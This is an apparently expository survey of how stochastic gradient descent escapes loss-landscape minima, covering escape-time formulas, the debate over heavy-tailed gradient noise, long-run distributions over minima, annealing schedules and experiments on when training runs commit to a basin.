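The exponential of this is the loss ratio f(b)/f(a) raised to the power 2B/(ηch). The power increases by 1/2 in a full calculation that also includes the changing temperature in the factor in front of the exponential.

With η = 0.1, B = 1, c = 1 and a loss ten times as high at the barrier as at the minimum, this exponential is 10¹⁰ for a minimum of curvature 2 but only 10² for one of curvature 10, so sharpness now affects the escape time exponentially.

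The level of the loss matters too, because the escape time depends on the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum. For curvature 2, a climb from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes a factor of 10¹⁰ to the escape time, while a climb from 1.01 to 1.1 contributes a factor of about 2.3. Under constant noise, the two escape times would be the same because the climbs have the same height.

Mori and colleagues derive the general power law for a minimum with n large Hessian eigenvalues and negligible curvature in all other directions. The escape time is proportional to the loss ratio raised to the power

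B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2

where h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route. More steep directions make escape faster, and the minimum becomes unstable once n reaches 2(B/(ηh) + 1). If B = 1 and all n eigenvalues equal h, this puts the trace of a stable minimum's Hessian below 2/η + 2h, close to the limit of 2/η from the stability analysis in the previous section.

To test the power law, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units until its loss settled near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds, averaged over 100 runs. The waiting times followed a power law with the exponent predicted for n = 9. However, they chose this n to fit the results, and another way of counting steep directions gave 12.7. The loss can also exceed a threshold without the network crossing a barrier, so the experiment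 tests the noise model and the fluctuations it predicts rather than escape from a minimum.

Xie and colleagues leave out the dependence on the loss and let the noise follow only the curvature. Their escape time is

(2π/|h_b|) · exp[(2B·ΔL/η) · (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)]

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the saddle, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Doubling both curvatures halves the exponent, so under this theory, too, runs leave sharp minima exponentially faster. Unlike in the power law, how fast a run escapes depends on the height of the barrier but not on the level of the loss.

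Xie and colleagues simulated escapes on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, with 100 runs per setting. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size, with 1/η, and with the inverse of the sharpness, which they varied by rescaling the parameters. This is good evidence that escape depends on these three quantities as predicted, but it doesn't distinguish between the two theories, because Mori and colleagues' power law predicts the same linear relationships.

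With more than one parameter, a run can leave a basin by many routes, and the one with the smallest exponent dominates when the noise is weak. If the noise is uneven, this route need not cross the lowest saddle. *Quasi–potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which noise whose strength varies with direction leads to a faster escape than noise that is equally strong in all directions.

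A run can also become permanently stuck if the noise shrinks with the loss. As the loss at the minimum approaches zero, the ratio in the power law grows without limit, and so does the escape time. At zero loss SGD has no noise, whereas a formula with constant noise still predicts an escape after a finite time. If the noise variance falls as the square of the loss, as Mori and colleagues saw with cross-entropy, the exponent in the escape time grows even faster, in proportion to 1/f(a) rather than log(1/f(a)).

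SGD can still leave a zero-loss minimum that is unstable at the chosen learning rate and batch size, but the one-dimensional SDE with noise proportional to the loss doesn't reproduce this instability.

### Real steps instead of continuous motion

All these formulas replace SGD with an SDE, an approximation that isn't guaranteed in general to stay accurate for as long as an escape takes. *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analyzing SGD's actual steps. It assigns each path a number A and proves that, for small η, SGD follows that path with probability roughly exp(−A/η). The values of A also determine how much time SGD spends near each minimum in the long run.

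For Gaussian noise of constant variance σ²/B, the most likely path up a barrier of height Δf has action 2B·Δf/σ². Dividing by η gives Δf/T, which is Kramers' exponent, so that exponent is correct for real SGD with small steps. For other noise, the action depends on the whole distribution, not just the variance. The theory requires noise that has no heavy tails and never vanishes, so it excludes minima with exactly zero loss, where sampling noise vanishes.

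The Gaussian formula can be wrong about whether escape is possible at all, because it accounts for the variance of the noise but not the rest of its distribution. Suppose we change the running example so that η = 0.1 and the noise in each step is either 0.25 or −0.25. Between the shallow minimum and the barrier top, the slope reaches −0.285. Near this point neither noise value can reverse the slope, so every step moves the run back toward the minimum and it never escapes. The SDE with the same noise variance predicts an escape after about 4 × 10²² time units, though no one would wait that long in practice.

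### Descent on a smoothed loss

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, also work with the actual steps, but ask when SGD fails to notice a minimum in the first place. They split each update into a noiseless step to y = x − η∇f(x) and a random displacement −ηω, where ω is the gradient noise. The next noiseless step starts from the displaced point, so on average it follows the gradient of

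g(y) = average of f(y − ηω) over the noise ω

SGD in effect descends a smoothed copy of the loss, in which the value at each point is the average loss around it. Smoothing removes narrow dips and keeps wide ones, so SGD can pass over a narrow minimum that would trap gradient descent.

The theorem needs the smoothed loss to slope toward some target point x*. More exactly, for a constant c > 0 and every y that a noiseless step can reach, the condition is

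−∇g(y) · (x* − y) ≥ c · ‖x* − y‖²

If the noise never exceeds r and η is small enough, then with probability at least 1/2 the squared distance from SGD to x* falls to order ηr²/c. SGD then stays near x* for a long time. One limit on η is 1/(2L), where L bounds the curvature of the original loss. A learning rate this low cannot make any minimum unstable, so the escape is due to noise alone.

The target may not be the global minimum of the original loss, because smoothing can also move or remove that minimum. The theorem also assumes the slope condition rather than deriving it. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the condition held along the paths of SGD in modern networks, but this is weaker evidence about the surface away from those paths.

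Smoothing the running example with symmetric noise of variance v per step gives

y⁴/4 − (1 − 3v)y²/2 + y/10 + constant

The shallow minimum disappears once v exceeds 0.198, or a typical displacement of 0.44 per step. With η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the typical displacement is 0.1 and smoothing barely changes the surface, yet Kramers' formula predicts that a run escapes after about 1,150 steps. The smoothed-loss view therefore explains how SGD passes over dips small compared with a single noisy step, while Kramers' formula describes escape from wider wells through many steps that happen to add up.

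Too much noise is also harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of several noise levels on a spiky one-dimensional function. Without noise, the runs stopped at many different minima; with moderate noise, they all gathered in a region around the target; and with strong noise, they wandered at random. Restarting from the region around the target with less and less noise brought the runs close to the target.

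### The dispute over heavy tails

A more basic objection is that the noise might not be close to Gaussian. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) proposes that it follows an α-stable distribution. The tail index α lies between 0 and 2, and the distribution is Gaussian when α is 2. When α is below 2, the probability of noise larger than z falls only as 1/z^α, so very large values are fairly common and the variance is infinite.

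In continuous time, such noise produces sudden jumps that can carry a run over a barrier without climbing it. When the noise is weak, the escape time in one dimension with two minima is proportional to w^α, where w is the distance from the minimum to the barrier top, and does not depend on the barrier's height. In the running example, w is 0.845 for the shallow minimum and 1.148 for the deep one, so with α = 1 a run would stay in the deep minimum only 1.36 times as long as in the shallow one. Kramers' formula gives a ratio of 47 at temperature 0.05 and about 400 million at 0.01.

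Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α in image-classification networks and found values between 1.0 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, except in very small convolutional networks, where α was lower. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates. They also saw accuracy drop suddenly early in training, when α was lowest. They interpret this as a jump but couldn't tell whether the run had moved to another basin. A later paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), again reports noise far from Gaussian at larger batch sizes.

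The main criticism is that they estimated α by pooling the noise values of all parameters into one sample and treating them as independent draws from a single distribution. Xie and colleagues point out that this can make Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed if its strength differs between parameters. Suppose every parameter has Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.01 for 99% of parameters and 1 for the other 1%. The pooled sample has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and about 0.3% of its values are at least ten standard deviations from zero. Such values practically never occur in a single Gaussian. This could also explain why batch size had little effect, since a larger batch reduces all the variances by the same factor.

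When Xie and colleagues instead compared noise across batches, it looked approximately Gaussian for batches larger than 16. Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019) tested this formally on several image networks in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. At regular points in training they drew 1,000 batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and tested whether the values in each direction were Gaussian. In ResNet18, the noise passed throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32.

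Non-Gaussian noise at batch size 32 doesn't support the α-stable model, because averaging α-stable noise keeps its tail index the same. Noise that is α-stable at 32 should therefore also look non-Gaussian at 4,096. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that SGD noise is neither Gaussian nor α-stable.

The noise also cannot literally have infinite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) notes that image data are bounded, so the variance must be finite. More generally, a finite dataset has only finitely many possible batches, so the variance is finite at any fixed parameters. Rare large steps could still matter over a real training run, even if their size is limited.

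The distribution of a run's position can also have heavy tails when the noise itself is Gaussian. If the noise variance grows with the loss, a run that has moved away from the minimum receives stronger noise, which can carry it farther. Mori and colleagues show that in one dimension the long-run density around a minimum is then proportional to L(θ)^(−(1 + B/(ηh))). This density falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. It matched simulations of linear regression except for a small deviation at a learning rate of 1.

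The evidence favors Gaussian noise for large batches, at least early in training, but does not settle the distribution for small batches. It is less informative about escape, which depends on the noise along one route. Şimşekli and colleagues' pooled samples and Panigrahi and colleagues' random directions both mix the noise of many parameters, so a few directions with unusually large noise could behave differently from the average.

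## Where SGD ends up in the long run, and how long the global minimum takes

An escape time describes a single exit from one basin. Over a very long run, SGD leaves and re-enters basins many times, and the share of time it spends near each minimum depends on how hard every move between minima is. Azizian and colleagues worked out these shares in 2024 by extending their analysis of SGD's actual steps from single paths to the whole landscape.

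### The cost of a path

Let σ² now be the variance of the noise in one batch gradient, so that it already includes the effect of the batch size. Without noise, SGD with small steps moves with velocity −∇f. To follow a path γ with some other velocity γ̇, the noise must average γ̇ + ∇f over many steps in a row. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability that n draws average u is roughly exp(−n‖u‖²/(2σ²)). A stretch of time dt contains dt/η steps, which leads to the path probability exp(−A/η) from the previous section, with

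A = ∫ ‖γ̇ + ∇f‖²/(2σ²) dt

This number A is the action of the path. For other noise Z, the term ‖u‖²/(2σ²) becomes the largest value of p·u − ln E[exp(p·Z)] over all vectors p.

A path that follows gradient flow downhill has zero action. For a climb, one can rewrite the numerator as

‖γ̇ + ∇f‖² = ‖γ̇ − ∇f‖² + 4γ̇·∇f

The last term integrates to 4Δf, where Δf is the height climbed. The action is therefore at least 2Δf/σ², and it equals this value when the path retraces gradient flow backward.

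The quasi-potential between two points is the smallest action of any path from one to the other, whatever its duration. It assigns a number C(i→j) to each move from critical point i to critical point j. A connected set of critical points counts as one point here.

### Energy levels and long-run shares

A spanning tree rooted at critical point i has one arrow leaving every other critical point, and following the arrows from any of them leads to i. The tree's weight is the sum of its arrows' weights, and the energy E(i) is the smallest weight of any such tree.

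The running example has three critical points. With σ² = 1, the move from the shallow minimum to the barrier top has weight 2 × 0.158 = 0.316, the move from the deep minimum to the top has weight 0.714, and moves down from the top have weight zero. The lowest-weight tree that ends at the deep minimum goes from the shallow minimum over the top, so the deep minimum has energy 0.316. By the same reasoning, the shallow minimum has energy 0.714. The barrier top has energy 1.03 because its tree includes both climbs.

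Azizian and colleagues proved that for small η, the long-run probability of finding SGD near critical point i is proportional to

exp(−E(i)/η)

up to an error in the energy that vanishes as η shrinks. SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near critical points. Every saddle and every maximum also has a higher energy than some minimum, so its share vanishes as η shrinks. Unlike the theorems on random starts, this result doesn't require the saddles to have a direction of negative curvature.

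For Gaussian noise of constant strength, the energy simplifies to 2f(i)/σ² plus a constant, because reversing a path changes its action by 2/σ² times the difference in loss between its ends. Reversing the arrows on the chain between i and j turns the least-action tree for i into one for j, and the changes add up to 2(f(j) − f(i))/σ². Barrier heights cancel out, so they affect how long a run takes to reach its long-run distribution but not the distribution itself.

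To leading order, the minimum where SGD is most likely to be found in the long run depends only on depth. In the running example, at η = 0.1 and σ² = 1 (temperature 0.05), the difference in depth alone would make the deep minimum about 54 times as likely as the shallow one. The deep well is also slightly narrower, which lowers the ratio to about 47, so it holds about 98% of the long-run probability. Without noise, only 54% of runs from a standard normal start end there.

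Kramers' formula roughly estimates how quickly the share of runs in the deep well rises from 54% to 98%. The table shows this share for η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 for single examples.

| Batch size | Temperature | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 56% | 99% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 54% | 54% | more than 99.9999% |

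Lower noise strengthens SGD's long-run preference for the deep minimum, but the preference takes longer to appear. With batches of five, the starting point still determines which minimum SGD is in after 100,000 steps.

Azizian and colleagues illustrate their theorem on Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem:

(x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)²

The test function has four minima, four saddles and one local maximum. A plot shows the distribution from 1,000 SGD runs of 20,000 steps each, with η = 0.01, alongside the predicted distribution. It illustrates how runs gather around minima, but it can't test whether SGD prefers deeper ones, because all four minima have a loss of zero.

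At low temperature, a Gibbs distribution gives wider minima more probability than narrower ones of equal depth. Each minimum's share is proportional to 1/√(product of its curvatures). On Himmelblau's function, this gives 34% to the flattest minimum, at (3, 2), and 16% to the sharpest, near (−3.78, −3.28). In this experiment, η times the largest curvature is about 1.3 at the sharpest minimum, so the steps are too long for these percentages to be accurate.

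### When flatness outweighs depth

The energies change under the noise model from the previous section, with variance c·h·f(x) near a minimum of curvature h. Climbing from loss f(a) to loss f(b) then costs

(2/(ch)) · ln(f(b)/f(a))

Consider two minima separated by a barrier where the loss is 1. The first has loss 0.01 and curvature 10, and the second has loss 0.1 and curvature 2. If c = 1 and each formula holds all the way up to the barrier, the effective barrier to leaving is 0.92 for the first minimum and 2.30 for the second. At η = 0.1, the long-run distribution then puts a million times as much probability near the second minimum as near the first, although the second has ten times the loss. With constant noise of σ² = 1, the first would be 6 times as likely as the second.

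Azizian and colleagues prove a version of this for many parameters. If the noise near a minimum is no stronger than the model allows, the energies of all other critical points exceed a bound that is inversely proportional to the minimum's curvature and grows only logarithmically with its depth. A flat enough minimum can therefore have the lowest energy even if it isn't the global minimum, and SGD with a small learning rate will then spend nearly all its time there. Nobody knows how often this happens in networks, because nobody has estimated the energies of a real network's minima.

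### The average time to the global minimum

In a second paper, from 2025, Azizian and colleagues asked how many steps SGD needs before it first comes within a small fixed distance of a global minimum. For small η, they proved that the average is

exp(J/η)

to leading order, where J depends on the starting point, the landscape and the noise. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby runs strongly enough.

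They demonstrate the result on the three-basin test function from the first section, a modified three-hump camel function. Its minima lie in a row with a saddle between neighbors, and the global minimum is on the left. The runs start near the middle minimum. By the formula in the paper, the left saddle is about 1.6 higher than this starting point, and the right saddle only about 0.8 higher. When noise is weak, most runs therefore cross the right saddle first and fall into the right minimum, which is about 4.9 below the left saddle.

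Leaving the right minimum takes a climb of about 4.1, which returns the run to the middle. From there it is again more likely to fall back to the right than to cross to the left. The difference of 0.8 between the two saddles measures how much more likely, and adding it to 4.1 gives the full 4.9. The result is

J = 2 · (height of the left saddle − height of the right minimum)/σ²

So the average time depends on the climb out of the right-hand minimum, even though this minimum doesn't lie between the start and the goal.

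For a general landscape, J is the largest value of

(cost of reaching the global minimum from trap p) − (cost of getting from the start to p)

over all traps p. The second term appears because an average weights each delay by its probability. If one run in a thousand falls into a trap that holds it for a billion steps, the trap adds a million steps to the average, even if all other runs finish in a thousand. A typical run can thus be much faster than the average when the costliest trap is hard to enter. On the camel function the trap is easy to enter, so the average describes most runs.

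The first term also comes from spanning trees. Azizian and colleagues take the energy of the global minimum and subtract the cost of the lowest-cost set of arrows that has one arrow fewer than a spanning tree and doesn't lead from p to the global minimum. In the running example, the global minimum has energy 0.316 at σ² = 1. When p is the shallow minimum, the smaller set is a single arrow from the barrier top down to either side, which has zero cost. J is therefore 0.316, the cost of climbing the barrier once.

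Halving the learning rate squares the leading factor, because exp(J/(η/2)) = exp(J/η)². In the running example, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this factor from 23 to about 550. The theorem leaves out slower-growing factors, which can be large in practice. Kramers' formula includes these factors and gives a wait of about 1,150 steps at η = 0.1 and about 54,000 at η = 0.05.

Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction that the logarithm of the time to reach the global minimum is linear in 1/η. They ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates on the camel function, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50. The best-fitting line had an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and a line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97. At a given learning rate, the times formed two clusters, roughly one for runs that went directly to the global minimum and one for runs that first got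 trapped on the right. In *How long until SGD finds the global minimum of a non-convex function?*, Malick (2026) reports a larger test with 12 learning rates and 10,000 runs at each.

Malick also shows that for constant Gaussian noise, J is at most 2/σ² times the difference in loss between the highest critical point and the lowest minimum that isn't global. If every minimum is global, J is zero and the average time no longer grows exponentially in 1/η.

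### Lowering the temperature during the run

SGD needs a high learning rate to cross barriers quickly and a low one to stay close to the best minimum once it gets there, so an obvious alternative to a constant rate is to start high and decrease it. Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metals, is the classical version of this idea. In its original form, the algorithm moves among a finite set of states by proposing a random neighboring state at each step. It accepts the proposal if the loss is lower, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−increase/T), where "increase" is the rise in loss and T is a temperature that slowly falls.

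Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found out exactly how slow the cooling must be. With the schedule

T(t) = c/log(1 + t)

the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d*, the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. Depth here means the climb needed on the way from that minimum to a global one. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, explain why d* is the threshold. An attempt to leave the deepest trap at time t succeeds with probability of about exp(−d*/T(t)), which under this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−d*/c). The sum of these probabilities over all t is infinite if c ≥ d*, so the run will escape however late it falls in. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and a run can stay trapped forever.

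Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, treat the continuous case, where a run follows the gradient and Gaussian noise supplies the temperature. The threshold is the same: cooling as E/ln t works when E is above the critical depth and can fail when E is below it. They also prove that the probability of still being more than δ above the minimum falls at least as fast as a power of time, with an exponent of nearly

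min(δ/E, (1 − E*/E)/2)

where E* is the critical depth. They show that the guarantee carries over to separate steps whose lengths shrink at a suitable rate. If E is twice E*, the exponent is at most 1/4, so halving the bound on the failure probability takes at least 16 times as long.

Logarithmic cooling is too slow to be useful. In the running example, where d* is 0.158, the fastest schedule that Hajek's condition would allow reaches temperature 0.01 after about 7 million units of time, or 70 million steps at η = 0.1. It reaches temperature 0.005 only after about 5 × 10¹³ units. Tang and Zhou's bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the more fundamental criticism that the constants in such bounds are often larger than the number of states, so the theory can't show that annealing is faster than checking every state.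 The theory also gives a better guarantee for a random walk that ignores the loss, if a run counts as successful once it has visited a global minimum.

*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for decreasing the learning rate. The result covers losses that are sums of many separate terms, each of which depends on only a few parameters, possibly after a rotation of the coordinates. For some of these losses, SGD with a constant learning rate low enough to settle within ε of the minimum needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters d. With a suitable decreasing schedule, the number of steps grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε, and SGD succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

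A sum of 1,000 independent copies of the running example shows why. The goal is a total loss within 1 of the minimum. At a constant temperature T, jitter around the minimum adds about T/2 per copy, so T can be at most 0.002. The leading factor in the time to cross one barrier is then exp(0.158/0.002), or about 10³⁴. A cooling run can first hold the temperature at about 0.038, where that factor is only about 66. The jitter is far too large at this temperature, but only about one copy in 200 is still in its shallow well. Rapid cooling then removes the jitter. The five or so copies left in the shallow well add about 0.2 each, so the total excess is roughly the allowed 1. A slightly lower holding temperature would leave some margin.

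In this calculation, cooling helps because the copies don't interact, so each can find its own deep well while the others are still moving. A neural network's weights do interact. Ozgul and colleagues expect similar gains when the interaction is weak, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. Their proof for SGD also assumes Gaussian noise and a technical condition that links SGD to the continuous process. Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists expect that no algorithm, and therefore no cooling schedule, is fast on every such function.

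### What this implies for real networks

Three features of ordinary training limit how far the long-run theory applies. Engineers usually change the learning rate during training and stop long before an exponentially long time has passed. The theorems cover only plain SGD, and Malick lists momentum and Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step for each parameter, as open directions. The theory also assumes some noise in every direction, but N examples have only N gradients, whose differences span at most N − 1 directions. At any given point, a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images therefore has no gradient noise in more than 99% of its directions.

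Even so, large networks often reach almost zero training loss within a practical time. This would be surprising if SGD had to rely on noise to escape deep traps, but research on wide networks suggests that such traps are rarely encountered in training.

Suppose a network with one output trains on squared error, and let r be the list of its errors on the N examples. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on each example (this J is unrelated to the exponent above). Under gradient flow, the errors follow

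dr/dt = −(1/N) · JJᵀr

If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above some κ > 0, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2κt/N), and training cannot get stuck at a local minimum with positive loss. This condition requires at least as many parameters as examples. In a very wide network with suitable random starting weights, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so JJᵀ stays close to its initial value and its smallest eigenvalue stays above κ.

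The proofs require networks much wider than those in use. According to the survey in Azizian and colleagues' second paper, the proofs require a width of order N² for standard Gaussian starting weights, or of order N under special conditions, where N is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, N² is 2.5 billion units per layer.

The same survey also reports that a network with a hidden layer of at least N units, where N is the number of training examples, has no bad local minima under certain conditions. Narrower networks generally have them, but layers of order √N units can make these minima arbitrarily shallow. For 50,000 examples, √N is about 224, though the required width may differ from this by a constant factor. Shallow minima matter little to SGD, because a trap of depth Δ contributes only exp(2Δ/(ησ²)) to the waiting time, which is close to 1 when Δ is well below the temperature.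 This plausibly explains why training succeeds at realistic widths, but the formula assumes noise that never vanishes, and gradient noise may be weak in the directions that lead out of a shallow trap.

When a network fits its training data, we can tell from its training loss that it is near a global minimum. Squared error and cross-entropy can't be negative, so a final training loss of 0.001 is at most 0.001 above the lowest possible value.

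Developers of large language models can't use this check if they train in a single pass over the data. SGD then in effect descends the average loss over all text of that kind, and the minimum of that loss is well above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The lowest loss the architecture could reach is unknown, so the gap between it and the final loss is unknown too. If another run with the same architecture and data source reaches a lower average loss, the first run's gap is at least the difference. But similar losses across many runs don't show that the gap is small, since all the runs could have stopped equally far above the minimum.

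## When a training run commits to one basin

In the long-run theory, SGD crosses every barrier many times, so its starting basin eventually stops mattering, but ordinary training ends long before that. The landscape around a run also changes as the loss falls, and a barrier that is low early in training can be high later. A run can therefore lose the ability to change basins while most of its training is still ahead. The freezing time is the point after which a run no longer changes basin.

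Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, give a theoretical reason to expect a long wait between settling in one basin and crossing to another. For standard Gaussian noise and isolated critical points, they prove that SGD goes through three stages, which they call descent, diffusion and tunneling. They also identify temporary equilibrium states that a run can reach within a practical training time. Networks whose loss landscapes have flat valley floors don't meet the assumption about critical points, so the evidence for early commitment comes mainly from experiments.

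### Branching a run into noiseless descent

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the freezing time of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained the network with SGD, saved checkpoints, and continued training from each one with gradient descent on the full batch of 1,000 images. Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise to carry it over a barrier, so each continuation should end in the valley the run occupied at that checkpoint.

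Yang and colleagues then compared the endpoints by the test images each misclassified. Comparing weights would be misleading, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Their measure, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of images that both endpoints misclassify divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. If two networks each misclassify 100 images and 80 of these are the same, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. They define the freezing time as the earliest checkpoint from which every pair of endpoints has a similarity above a high threshold.

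In a run with learning rate η = 0.05 and batch size B = 50, training continued from early checkpoints ended at quite different solutions, while training continued from later checkpoints ended at nearly the same one. Up to the freezing time, later checkpoints tended to lead to flatter solutions with lower test loss. After it, flatness and test loss changed less. Averages over 20 runs showed the same trend. Flatness is the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. In most settings, freezing occurred by the step when the network first classified every training image correctly.

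Every run has a freezing time under this definition, because the last checkpoint always matches itself, so the evidence for commitment is that freezing came early. Similar errors could also mean that the network's outputs were changing more slowly, with no barrier involved. But Yang and colleagues also found that independent runs from the same start ended in distinct clusters, all with zero training error, and that the loss rose along the paths between clusters, which suggests separate valleys.

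### The effect of noise on freezing and flatness

To see how noise affects freezing, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same starting weights at each setting. They multiplied the freezing time in steps by η to convert it to SDE time, and the converted time rose with η/B. Runs with stronger noise therefore had more time to move between valleys.

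Runs with stronger noise also ended farther apart and, on average, at flatter solutions, but their test accuracy hardly differed. The best of the 20 runs reached a higher accuracy with stronger noise, but a wider spread of results would produce this even if the average stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also present results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to illustrate that the early dynamics are not specific to MNIST.

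Yang and colleagues argue that SGD can favor flat valleys even when all valleys are stable, and that the stability limits of Wu and colleagues aren't needed to explain this preference. Their network experiments can't separate the two explanations, because a higher learning rate or a smaller batch also makes sharp minima less stable, so they built a model in which noise alone moves runs between valleys.

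### A model with two valleys

The model has two parameters. Training moves a run slowly along y, and x determines which of two valleys it is in. The loss is

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0

For a fixed y, the loss consists of two parabolas that meet at a ridge at x = 0. Their curvatures are 2/f₁ and 2/f₂, so f₁ and f₂ measure flatness. Yang and colleagues chose g₁ and g₂ so that both valley floors lie ΔL below the ridge, so any preference for one valley must come from flatness rather than depth. The right valley is always flatter than the left by the same factor, γ = f₁/f₂. As y grows, both valleys become flatter and the ridge becomes higher.

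The gradient noise has covariance 2σH, where H is the Hessian and σ is inversely dependent on the batch size. If q = ησ is the noise level, the temperature in a valley of flatness f is 2q/f. The flatter valley is therefore colder. The exponent in Kramers' formula for leaving a valley is then

ΔL · f/(2q)

Suppose the flatness values are 1.5 and 1, the barrier is 1 and the noise level is 0.1. The exponent is then 7.5 for the flatter valley and 5 for the sharper one, so the difference of 2.5 makes escape from the flatter valley about 12 times slower. If y stays fixed long enough for many crossings, the approximation that Yang and colleagues derive for the share of runs in the flatter valley is

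1/(1 + √(f₂/f₁) · exp(−ΔL(f₁ − f₂)/(2q)))

This gives 94%. Halving the noise level doubles the difference between the exponents to 5 and raises the share to 99%.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues calculate that noise of equal strength in both valleys would put γ/(1 + γ), or 60%, of runs in the flatter one. They get this from the average time a run takes to reach the ridge, but a run at the ridge is more likely to slide down the steeper side, which leads to the sharper valley. Integrating the Gibbs density, which accounts for this, gives 55%.

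The 94% also depends on how the noise is treated at the ridge, where its strength jumps from one valley's value to the other's. Integrating the density from the equation that Yang and colleagues use gives 92%, while setting the noise by the position at the start of each step, as SGD does, gives 95%. All these versions have the same exponent, which accounts for most of the preference.

### Why stronger noise can still favor the flatter valley

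At a fixed y, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. This seems to contradict the network experiments, but y changes during a run. As the run moves along y, the product of barrier height and flatness grows until crossings become so rare that the run stays in its current valley. Which valley that is depends on the preference for the flatter one at that moment.

Suppose crossings effectively stop once the exponent for leaving the sharper valley reaches 5. At noise level 0.1, this happens when ΔL · f₂ reaches 1. At noise level 0.05, it happens earlier, when ΔL · f₂ reaches 0.5. With γ = 1.5, the exponent for leaving the flatter valley is 7.5 in both cases, so both runs stop crossing with a 94% chance of being in the flatter valley. The run with less noise would have had a 99% chance if it had kept crossing until ΔL · f₂ reached 1.

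In this simplified calculation, the later freezing exactly cancels the weaker preference. Yang and colleagues use a more careful criterion, in which a run freezes when its escapes become slow compared with the rate at which the preference itself is changing. The odds of ending in the flatter valley are then proportional to

q^((γ − 1)/2)

For γ = 1.5, four times as much noise multiplies the odds by about 1.4. That would raise a share of 93.7% to 95.5%, so the formula predicts only a small benefit from stronger noise. Replacing the sharp ridge in this model with a smooth one would also change the exponent.

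The simulations show a larger effect. Yang and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times at each setting, starting half the runs on each side. The share that ended in the flatter valley rose sharply with both η and σ. If the noise were too weak for any run to cross, this share would stay at 50%, so stronger noise can raise it simply by letting runs leave the side they started on.

More noise helps only up to a point, because the product of barrier height and flatness eventually levels off in this model. If ΔL · f₂ levels off at 1, a run with q = 1 has exponents of only 0.5 and 0.75 even at the end, so it keeps crossing between valleys, with only a slight bias toward the flatter one.

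The model resembles simulated annealing, except that the temperature 2q/f falls because the valleys become flatter, while the learning rate stays constant. Yang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use learning-rate and batch-size schedules to control how long a run explores before it freezes.

### Two copies from a shared checkpoint

Another way to test for commitment is to finish training the same network twice. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the highest error on the line was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies, they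 counted the network as stable to SGD noise from step k.

A small network on MNIST was stable from its random starting weights. For the four larger networks, copies made at the start ended so far apart that the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. All four became stable later in training, as measured by test error:

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
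|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. When Frankle and colleagues measured the stability of their two ImageNet networks by training error instead of test error, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint they tested.

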